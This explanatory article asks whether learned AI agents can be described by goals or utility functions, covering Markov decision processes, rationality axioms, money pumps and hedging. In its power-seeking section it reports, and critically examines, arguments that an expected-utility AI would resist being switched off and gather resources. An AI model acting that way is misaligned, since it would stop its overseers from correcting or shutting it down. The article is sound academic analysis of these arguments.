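# Whether learned AI agents can be described by fixed goals or utility functions

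## What a goal, a reward and a utility function say about an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, which in turn affect what it observes next. A chess program and a language model that browses the web and books flights are both agents. People commonly describe an agent by a goal, which is something it tries to bring about, or by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Where programmers have written the goal into the code, anyone can check the description by reading the code. Most current agents are learned instead. Training adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the system scores well, and nobody writes a goal into the weights. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed goal or a utility function still describes such a system,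 partly because they mean different things by "describe".

### A mouse and some cheese

A simple example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate the terms goal, reward and utility function. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with a block of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. Someone who watches it reach the cheese ten times in a row will probably conclude that it is trying to get the cheese.

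A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese. An action is a move the mouse can make. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and it can include probabilities. "Toward the cheese", "always left" and "toward the cheese with probability 0.8" are all policies. A goal set contains the states that count as success, here every state in which the mouse has the cheese. All other states count as failure. The set does not rank successes, so getting the cheese after a thousand steps is as good as getting it after one.

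A reward function can make finer distinctions than a goal because it assigns a number to each step of the agent's experience, for instance +1 for getting the cheese and −0.01 for every move. The return is the sum of those rewards over a whole course of events, usually with later rewards discounted.

The standard setting for these ideas is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. For a policy π, the expected return is

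V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, E is the average over everything left to chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step and as 0.81 on the third. Discounting has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the run ends there.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the methods that train agents by reward, puts the maximising of summed rewards under the heading of maximum expected utility. The two ideas are close relatives, though utility is the more general. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a utility function u on whole trajectories, complete courses of events from start to finish. Writing τ for a trajectory, the expected utility of a policy is

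EU(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × u(τ)

with the sum running over all trajectories. If u simply adds up discounted rewards, this is the expected return again. If u is 1 for trajectories that end inside a goal set and 0 for the rest, it is the probability of success. A utility function can also depend on features that no single step reveals, such as whether the mouse ever crossed its own track, and a Markov reward cannot always reproduce those.

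### Acting on partial information

Real agents seldom know the full state. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and several states may produce the same observation. The agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it currently gives to the possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the agent can act as well using its belief state as using its full history, because a correctly computed belief state contains all the useful information in that history.

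Their illustration has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief shifts to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 on the first, second and fourth squares. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. It is now probably on the fourth square, next to the eastern wall. A step west would reach the goal with probability about 0.68 and a step east with about 0.22, so the agent turns round, although its goal has not changed.

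A policy can therefore carry out a conditional plan, one whose later steps depend on what the agent learns on the way. MacDermott and colleagues give a two-step version of their example, in which the mouse smells the direction of the cheese, moves, smells again and moves again. Suppose instead that there is no smell at the start. From there the mouse can enter the left or the right arm of the maze directly, each a dead end, or walk forward to a junction where the smell is clear and choose an arm from there. It has two moves, cheese is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Guessing an arm gives an expected return of 0.5. Walking to the junction and then following the smell gives 0.9. The better policy has three entries:

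- at the start, go forward
- at the junction with the smell on the left, go left
- at the junction with the smell on the right, go right.

If the smell were right only with probability p, the plan would be worth 0.9p, which still beats guessing when p is above about 0.56.

The first move of this plan does not reach the cheese, wherever the cheese is. A mouse that knew the location in advance would skip the junction and earn a return of 1. The behaviour is therefore information-sensitive, meaning that it changes with what the mouse knows even when the facts stay the same, but a single reward function accounts for all of it. Kaelbling and colleagues' framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since almost every action does some of both. So a detour or a change of course is not by itself evidence against a fixed goal.

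### Fit, prediction and mechanism

The statement "this agent can be described by a utility function" can mean any of three things. The fit claim is that some utility function, however contrived, agrees with everything the agent does. The prediction claim is that a simple utility function correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations. The mechanism claim is that the agent internally represents such a function and uses it to choose.

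Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does after each possible history and 0 to anything else. A function that gives every outcome the same number also works, since every action is then equally good. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that modelling something as the maximiser of a constant makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They reserve the term "non-trivial" for agents whose policy differs between at least two settings of the surrounding system. Levine notes that the same behaviour is also consistent with many pairings of a goal with a picture of the world. For example, a mouse that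 walks away from the cheese may want it and be wrong about where it is, or dislike it and be right. Arguments that derive a utility function from rationality axioms, which are conditions on preferences, therefore constrain behaviour only if they show more than that some utility function fits it.

Predicting behaviour is harder. Nobody can write down the twitching creature's utility function without already knowing every twitch, whereas "get the cheese" is short and lets an observer predict moves in mazes they have never seen. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure of goal-directedness on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour. Psychologists have long run a similar test on rats. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recounts a version in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze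 to a new place. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps running there, it seems to be acting from habit. Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat. When its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it chills the room, calling for more cold air the colder the room gets. "Keeps the room at 20 degrees" therefore predicted its behaviour only while the wiring stayed the same.

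Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such tests can settle what the goal is. The mouse's behaviour in the mazes observed so far is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it doesn't show whether the mouse would still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model suits the system, with no objective fact behind it. The difficulty is real, but attributing a goal can still give testable predictions. If the experimenter swaps the piece of cheese for another, "any cheese" and "this cheese" imply different behaviour, and one of the predictions will be wrong. A claim to predict behaviour therefore needs a stated range of situations, and success in one range is weak evidence about another.

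Good prediction does not establish the mechanism claim. Kaelbling and colleagues describe value iteration, an algorithm that uses a reward function to work out the best action in every state. An engineer could run it, load the finished table of states and actions into a robot, and delete the reward function. An observer who guessed the deleted function would predict the robot very well in the states the table covers, even though the robot only looks up entries. Conversely, an agent may compute with a goal, but predicting its behavior also requires knowing its beliefs. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination. The drone may well compute with the goal its makers intended, but it will still deliver the pizza to the highway.

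Grace argues that what happens inside an agent matters even when its outward behavior looks the same. Grace's example is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea and will probably drive off once the argument ends. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, objected that nobody has explained which internal features of a real system would count as its preferences, and that Grace's own account falls back on behavioral tendencies. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character. One can prove theorems about health points, and they bear some relation to health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many of them as possible would go badly wrong. The objection has little force for a program with a scoring rule in its source code,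 since one can point to the lines, but it is serious for a trained network, because the claim about mechanism stays vague until someone specifies what to look for.

Some work on AI safety, such as *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), leaves open whether developers have literally trained AI systems to pursue goals or whether preferences are a useful tool for describing behaviour. The paper acknowledges that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and it treats its results as holding for a given prompt. The results are therefore claims about predicting a model's behaviour under that prompt.

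These differences matter to anyone predicting or correcting an AI system. If a simple utility function predicts the system's behaviour, developers can use it to anticipate what the system will do in situations they have not tested. If the system also computes with that function, they may be able to find it and change it. A function that only fits observed behaviour does not let them do either. Developers also cannot safely use the training reward instead because, as Levine points out, a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its goal. The evidence in later sections therefore has to be judged separately for fit, prediction and mechanism.

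### The form of a goal and its meaning

Two people can write down different utility functions for the same agent without disagreeing. Abel and Ho explain this with the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, what the expression stands for. An active sentence and its passive counterpart, for example, can differ in syntax but have the same semantics. Abel and Ho treat rewards and utilities as syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, but a reward function stands for a preference ordering over policies, which comes from combining the rewards into an expected return.

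Three possible policies for the one-step mouse are to go toward the cheese, always go left, and go away from the cheese. With utility 1 for cheese and 0 for none, their expected utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying every utility by 20 and subtracting 3 changes these to 17, 7 and −3. The order of the policies is the same, so on Abel and Ho's account the two utility functions mean the same thing. In general, u and au + b express the same preferences whenever a is positive.

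Less obvious changes to how a goal is written can also preserve its meaning. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus of 1 for each step that brings the mouse nearer the cheese, with no discounting. A mouse that shuffles forward and back forever now collects more than one that eats the cheese and ends the run. Subtracting 1 for each step away fixes this, because gains and losses then cancel and every route to the cheese earns the same total bonus. Abel and Ho cite the general result that a bonus is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it is a difference of potentials, meaning a number assigned to the new state minus the number assigned to the old one. In their looser everyday example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend roughly the same conduct, but a person who skips dinner achieves only the first. Whether two goals mean the same thing can therefore depend on which policies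 are available.

The form of a goal still matters. "Cook at home more" is the easier goal to plan from, because one can start by thinking of a single dish. Form also affects how goals can be combined, which differs from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging its two best routes produces a path up the middle that misses both small cheeses, while combining the goals before planning produces a route that collects all three. Watching an agent's behaviour can reveal at most its ordering over policies, which is the meaning of its goal. The mechanism claim is about form, and two systems that rank today's policies identically may store that ranking in different forms that make them behave differently when the task changes.

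## Arguments from rationality axioms

The mouse's utility function was easy to write down because someone had already decided what the mouse wanted. Rationality axioms apply more generally, because any agent that satisfies all of them ranks its options exactly as some utility function would. Several writers on AI safety have argued that a capable enough AI will satisfy these axioms whatever its builders intended, because an agent that violates them needlessly gives up things it wants.

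### The four axioms and their theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result of this kind in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four axioms, given here with everyday examples:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. A customer who likes coffee more than tea satisfies this, as does one who finds them exactly as good. A customer who cannot compare them does not.
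- Transitivity. If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z. Someone who ranks coffee above tea and tea above water also ranks coffee above water.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of Z replaces part of each. Suppose a faulty machine has a 30% chance of pouring water whichever button the customer presses. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should still press the coffee button.
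- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. A person will cross a quiet road for a cheaper sandwich, accepting a tiny risk of being run over, but would not cross a motorway for it.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If coffee has a utility of 1 and water has a utility of 0, then the utility of tea is the chance of coffee, with water otherwise, that the customer would find exactly as good as tea for certain. If that chance is 0.6, tea has a utility of 0.6. This predicts that the customer will not swap the tea for a coin flip between coffee and water, which has an expected utility of only 0.5.

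The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point, because rescaling and shifting the numbers, as with the mouse's utilities, are the only changes that keep every preference the same. Squaring them, for example, gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the drinks in the same order but makes the coin flip better than the tea. So it makes sense to say that the difference in utility between water and tea is one and a half times the difference between tea and coffee, but not that coffee is twice as good as some other drink.

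The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms can be described compactly. Three drinks can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, but three numbers, one for each drink, are enough to rank them all. The agent's own preferences determine which drink gets the highest number. The claim that an agent loses something, such as money, by breaking the axioms comes from separate arguments.

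### Money pumps

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how a seller can take money from a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer starts with a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. The customer then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. If the seller charged a penny for every swap, each repetition of the cycle would cost the customer three cents. Keeping the original slice would leave the customer with the same pizza and more money, so making the swaps is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in some way the customer cares about and worse in no way.

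Cyclic preferences can harm an agent even when no seller exploits them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles.

The money pump for independence is less obvious. Yudkowsky builds it from the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

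The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip. Heads pays nothing, while tails leads to either the certain million or the $5 million gamble, depending on a switch that starts at the certain million. Before the flip, the customer pays the seller a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the customer pays another penny to move it back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, the customer loses one penny after heads and two after tails. However, a customer who foresaw the second payment could decline the first, so this money pump works only on people who don't look ahead. Some kinds of hedging also violate independence, and those violations can look sensible.

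Nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. For example, a person who will accept no risk of being run over would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a trillion. Each penny buys a reduction in risk that the person wants, so this is not a true money pump, even though the spending looks extravagant.

### From pumps to predictions about AI

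Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines, arguing that "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some utility function or be open to exploitation. Competition in markets and in evolution removes only the irrationalities that competitors currently exploit. A self-improving AI would examine its own structure and "consider not just threats that currently exist but all possible vulnerabilities", removing them where this did not take too many resources. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) adds that such systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions. A money-pump argument cannot establish this claim about an agent's internal mechanism, because the argument concerns only behaviour.

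Yudkowsky makes the more guarded claim that people may be unable to spot the inconsistencies of an AI much cleverer than they are, even though perfect consistency usually takes too much computation to achieve. He describes the known results as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", but acknowledges in a footnote that the essay's own demonstrations are not proofs.

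One of these demonstrations concerns a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. It would be a mistake for the administrator to spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child if the same money could buy ten dialysis machines that would save 30 people. An administrator who never makes such mistakes behaves as if each life had a consistent price, even if he or she refuses to think of one. This argument starts from what the administrator wants, and gives no reason to expect that an agent will want that or anything else about the state of the world.

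### Any policy maximises some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is nearly empty, because a utility function like the one Grace gave to the twitching creature can be written for any policy at all. If it pays 1 for each step that follows the policy, then over 100 steps the policy earns 100, and an agent that acts differently earns less. (If a run can end early, the function must also pay 0 for every step after the first deviation. Otherwise the agent might deviate in order to prolong the run.)

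Shah rejects the last step of a three-step argument: people will not be able to notice exploitable inconsistencies in an AI much smarter than they are, so they should model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous because they gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off. Shah argues that the danger comes from agents with goals, and that the axioms are equally compatible with utility functions that describe no goal in the ordinary sense. For example, nobody can exploit a robot that twitches at random, because it has no preferences, but it gathers no resources either.

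Making the robot intelligent does not change this in principle, because it might predict the world very accurately and never use the predictions when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that does not follow from the axioms. Shah also considers a world without chance, where the AI could foresee everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in the real world, it should be dangerous there too. Yet most of the axioms would not apply in that world, and the rest would require only that the AI rank outcomes consistently, which is a weak basis for predicting catastrophe. Shah still thinks, for reasons other than the axioms, that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

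A related argument removes individual violations by describing the outcomes more finely. A utility function could assign 0 to mushroom pizza at noon, 1 to pineapple at 12:01, 2 to onion at 12:02, and 3 to mushroom at 12:03. If a penny is worth less than one unit of utility, each of the customer's three trades was an improvement, even though they led back to mushroom pizza.

Sometimes it is right to describe outcomes in finer detail. A person who has just eaten a wonderful meal might gladly pay to be hungry again and eat another, because they value the eating itself and are not simply cycling between preferring hunger and preferring fullness. In the Allais case, people might say that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings are worth something, but thinks it unwise to let a minute of comfort decide a choice about millions of dollars. This is advice about what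 to value, which does not follow from the axioms. If an agent may care about any difference between outcomes, no series of choices can prove it inconsistent, because the second pineapple slice can always count as a different option from the first.

### Which utility functions count

Defenders reply that they mean utility functions over a restricted set of things. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers an agent that values only the state of the world at some final time, in a setting without chance. For example, an agent might always stay where it starts among three rooms, red, blue and green, each with doors to the other two. From the red room it could have gone to the blue or the green one, so if its policy is optimal, it must value red at least as much as either. The same reasoning applies from the other two rooms, so it must value all three equally. The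 policy is therefore optimal only if the agent does not care which room it ends up in.

In general, a policy fails to fit any more interesting values exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together in this way. The result holds even if no one offers the agent trades, and Wentworth and Lorell expect it to extend easily to approximately optimal policies. It shows that the theory constrains the behavior of agents that care mainly about distant results.

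However, the result rules out some policies only because it restricts rewards to the final state. Wentworth and Lorell point out that any policy becomes optimal again if the agent can also receive rewards at earlier steps, for example for staying put. The same happens if the final state includes a record of the route, such as a log file, because the agent can then value one route over another. The proof also fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in, as most real agents are.

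Another reply allows utility over whole histories but counts only simple functions. A function that listed a separate correct action for every possible history would need a table too large for any physical machine. But simplicity alone does not exclude the unwanted cases. "Always go left" is a short rule, and "one point for every step to the left" is an equally short utility function, though a mouse that maximises it will miss the cheese half the time. Defenders must also require that utility depend on results in the world.

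None of the four axioms contains that condition, or any condition about simplicity. For example, the twitching creature satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if it ranks lotteries by the average of its 1s and 0s.

Support for the condition that AI agents act to bring about outcomes has to come from how they are trained. Developers often train agents with scores that depend on results. An agent that kept returning to where it started would score badly, and training would tend to remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect some behaviour directed at outcomes, and it doesn't depend on the rationality axioms. How much such behaviour to expect depends on what the training rewarded and how closely later situations resemble those in training.

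### Incomplete preferences

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, both start from the axioms and do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

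The fact that an agent will choose something when it has to does not show that its preferences are complete, because it may have had no ranking of the options rather than being indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes the two cases by improving one option slightly. A person who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. A person torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when someone adds a dollar to the egg, in which case their preferences are incomplete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wrote that allowing for such cases might be "more realistic", in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote at the start of their work on incomplete preferences.

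There is a money pump aimed at such people. Someone who owns the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, because they prefer neither side of either trade. They would then have lost a dollar. Unlike the pizza customer, they did not prefer the new option at either step and could have refused it. Thornley proposes that people who have turned down an option should never later choose anything they consider worse than it. Someone who follows this rule and has given up the egg and the dollar would keep the album when offered the egg alone.

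Thornley also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. It would not have done so if both were worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to take C, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A.

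The result also weakens the case for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for them in a 2022 book, but as Thornley points out, those arguments assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Shah answered with a small theorem of the general kind that Thornley had said did not exist. If an agent has a price it would pay to move from the first to the second of every pair of situations, and no round trip costs it money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. As Shah had noted, the theorem also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every pair. Shah agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition but found the definition strange. Shah also regarded the doubt about completeness as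 a version of the earlier objection that the theorems do not show that an agent must have preferences at all.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, another critic asked for a concrete situation in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences without seeming foolish. Thornley replied, "Working on it." The request was fair, because an agent following the rule could avoid the pump, but that doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. Others have argued that an agent with incomplete preferences would benefit from committing in advance to choices that amount to a complete ranking. Thornley answers that they assume the agent chooses short-sightedly, like a committee of sub-agents in which any member can veto a trade.

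Shah's construction also applies to the owner of the egg, because the owner's behaviour is a policy and so is consistent with some utility function over whole histories. Thornley's claim, however, concerns utilities for the egg and the album themselves. If the owner has no preference between the album and the egg, or between the album and the egg plus a dollar, the album would need the same utility as each of them, but the egg and the egg plus a dollar have different utilities.

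### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms could be exploited, developers and training might not remove every violation. The philosopher Adam Bales compares the benefits of removing them with the drawbacks. Vulnerability to a money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the goods to trade. Such a person can often use fraud or economic pressure instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

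Some successful organisations are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose one member of a company board ranks three plans Z, X, Y, a second ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Presumably the cycles seldom do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

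Removing inconsistencies can also take a lot of effort. Finding the action with the highest expected utility is intractable when an agent distinguishes very many possible states. Effort spent on consistency is also unavailable for other improvements, such as learning more about the world.

Bales also identifies a problem for Omohundro's self-improving machine. Suppose an AI with the cyclic pizza preferences designs a successor that ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last. The successor will pay to replace mushroom with onion, even though the original AI prefers mushroom to onion. An inconsistent agent may therefore have a reason not to make its successor consistent.

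Bales concludes that pressure against exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations where exploitation is likely. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it supports predictions only about those situations.

### Power-seeking and the assumption of expected utility

Much of the reasoning about dangerous AI assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Omohundro argued from this assumption that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general and exact version of the argument. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and its power at any point is the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can still bring about.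 Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

Some of the results support the view that agents seek power. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch than the second. If the first branch extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

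Many choices do not fit either pattern, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of branches and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Which branch offers more useful power can depend on what the agent wants. For example, an agent might choose between two branches that lead to the same three outcomes. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other two. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, the first branch gives an expected utility of 1 and the second gives 4/5. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the first gives 1/2 and the second gives 3/5.

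The results also depend on the kind of agent. An expected-utility maximiser in Tarsney's framework ranks the situations it could enter in a fixed order, regardless of the alternatives or its past choices. The owner of the egg has no such fixed order, because whether they will accept the egg alone depends on what they have already turned down. The twitching creature also falls outside the framework, because its utility depends on its actions along the way and not on the final outcome.

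Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". One possible justification is that training would penalise and eliminate agents that are open to sure losses. Tarsney is sceptical of this, and refers readers to Thornley and Bales. Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power as such, and might refuse it even when it would serve their other goals. If such agents are possible, no result can guarantee that an agent will choose the more powerful branch. Tarsney suggests that the weaker results might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it. Developers do have such a reason if they have successfully trained a system to avoid seeking power.

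If a model's measured preferences depend on the prompt, as *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) acknowledges, describing the same model could require a different utility function when the prompt changes.

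## Decision problems that involve hedging

Like the mouse at the junction, an agent can choose differently after learning something even though its utility function hasn't changed. A change of information is easiest to tell from a change of values when the sensible choice for an agent that doesn't know its situation is an option that wouldn't be best in any of the situations it might be in. Choosing such an option is called hedging, and philosophers have a standard example of it.

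### Ten miners and two shafts

Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, each shaft half fills and the lowest miner drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take the case from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. The number of miners saved is as follows:

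| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that rescuers who don't know where the miners are ought to block neither shaft, and they expect most moral theories to agree. If the rescuers learn that the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block shaft A.

These verdicts produce a puzzle about the word "ought". If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, yet they ought to block neither. Many philosophers reply that "ought" has two senses, one relative to all the facts and one relative to the available evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that an adviser who knows where the miners are, and says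 "No, you ought to block A", is disagreeing with the rescuers, not using "ought" in a different sense. They conclude that inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P" is not always valid for sentences of this kind.

We can describe the rescuers without settling that dispute. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that fixed values and a body of information together determine a ranking of actions by the average value of their possible results, given that information. New information can then change the ranking without changing the values. This leaves open what form the fixed values must take.

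### No goal set fits both choices

Suppose that an agent blocks neither shaft when it doesn't know where the miners are, and blocks shaft A when it knows they are in A. The simplest description would be that the agent maximises the probability of success, where success means that the number of survivors is in a goal set G. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses this type of description when it defines an intention as a set of states that an agent has committed to reach.

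Let g(n) be 1 if n survivors count as success and 0 if they do not. With the two shafts equally likely, blocking neither succeeds with probability g(9), and blocking either one succeeds with probability ½g(10) + ½g(0). Blocking neither is strictly best only if

g(9) > ½g(10) + ½g(0).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so g(9) must be 1, and "nine saved" is in the set. Once the agent knows that the miners are in A, blocking A saves ten and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking A is then strictly best only if g(10) > g(9), so g(9) must be 0, and "nine saved" is outside the set. No set meets both conditions, and the same contradiction arises for probabilities other than one half.

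The word "strictly" matters here. When the agent doesn't know where the miners are, the goal "save at least nine" gives the right answer, since blocking neither shaft is certain to succeed and blocking one succeeds half the time. But when the agent knows the miners are in shaft A, blocking A and blocking neither are both certain to succeed, so an observer relying on this goal could not predict that the agent would save the tenth miner.

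A more detailed goal set, which also specifies where the miners are and what the agent did, fails as well. Suppose the agent would block whichever shaft it knew the miners to be in. Blocking A is strictly best when the miners are in A only if blocking neither counts as failure there, and the same holds for B. Blocking neither would then be certain to fail, so it could not be the best choice for an agent that doesn't know where the miners are. The goal set can avoid this only if it also specifies what the agent knew, for instance by counting nine survivors as success for an ignorant rescuer and as failure for an informed one. This would again be redescribing outcomes until the description fits the agent's choices.

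The proof depends on each action having only one possible result once the location is known. Suppose instead that there is only one miner, who has a 90% chance of surviving if both shafts stay open. An agent with the goal "the miner survives" would block neither shaft if it did not know the miner's location, because that gives a 0.9 chance of success, compared with 0.5 for blocking one. If it knew the location, it would block the miner's shaft, which raises the chance from 0.9 to 1. An agent with a goal set can therefore hedge to improve its chance of success. However, because a goal set only divides results into successes and failures, the agent cannot strictly prefer a guaranteed middling result to a gamble and also strictly prefer a better result to the middling one.

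### Counting survivors

A utility function equal to the number of miners saved explains both choices, because only the agent's probabilities change between them. When the agent doesn't know which shaft the ten miners are in, blocking neither has an expected utility of 9 and blocking either one has 5. When it knows they are in A, blocking A has an expected utility of 10 and blocking neither still has 9.

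These two choices do not determine the utility function. If ten survivors are worth 10 and none are worth 0, any value for nine survivors between 5 and 10 gives the same result. A value of 4 would keep the three outcomes in the same order but make the ignorant agent gamble. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who credit the point to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, illustrate it with a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best. The driver should slow down anyway, because a collision is so much worse than a short delay. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding might be reasonable, even with the same probabilities and the same order of outcomes.

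A utility function that counts survivors also predicts choices in cases that weren't used to construct it. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A has an expected utility of 10p, which exceeds the 9 from leaving both shafts open only when p is above 0.9. The agent should leave both shafts open when it is 85% sure of A, and block A when it is 95% sure.

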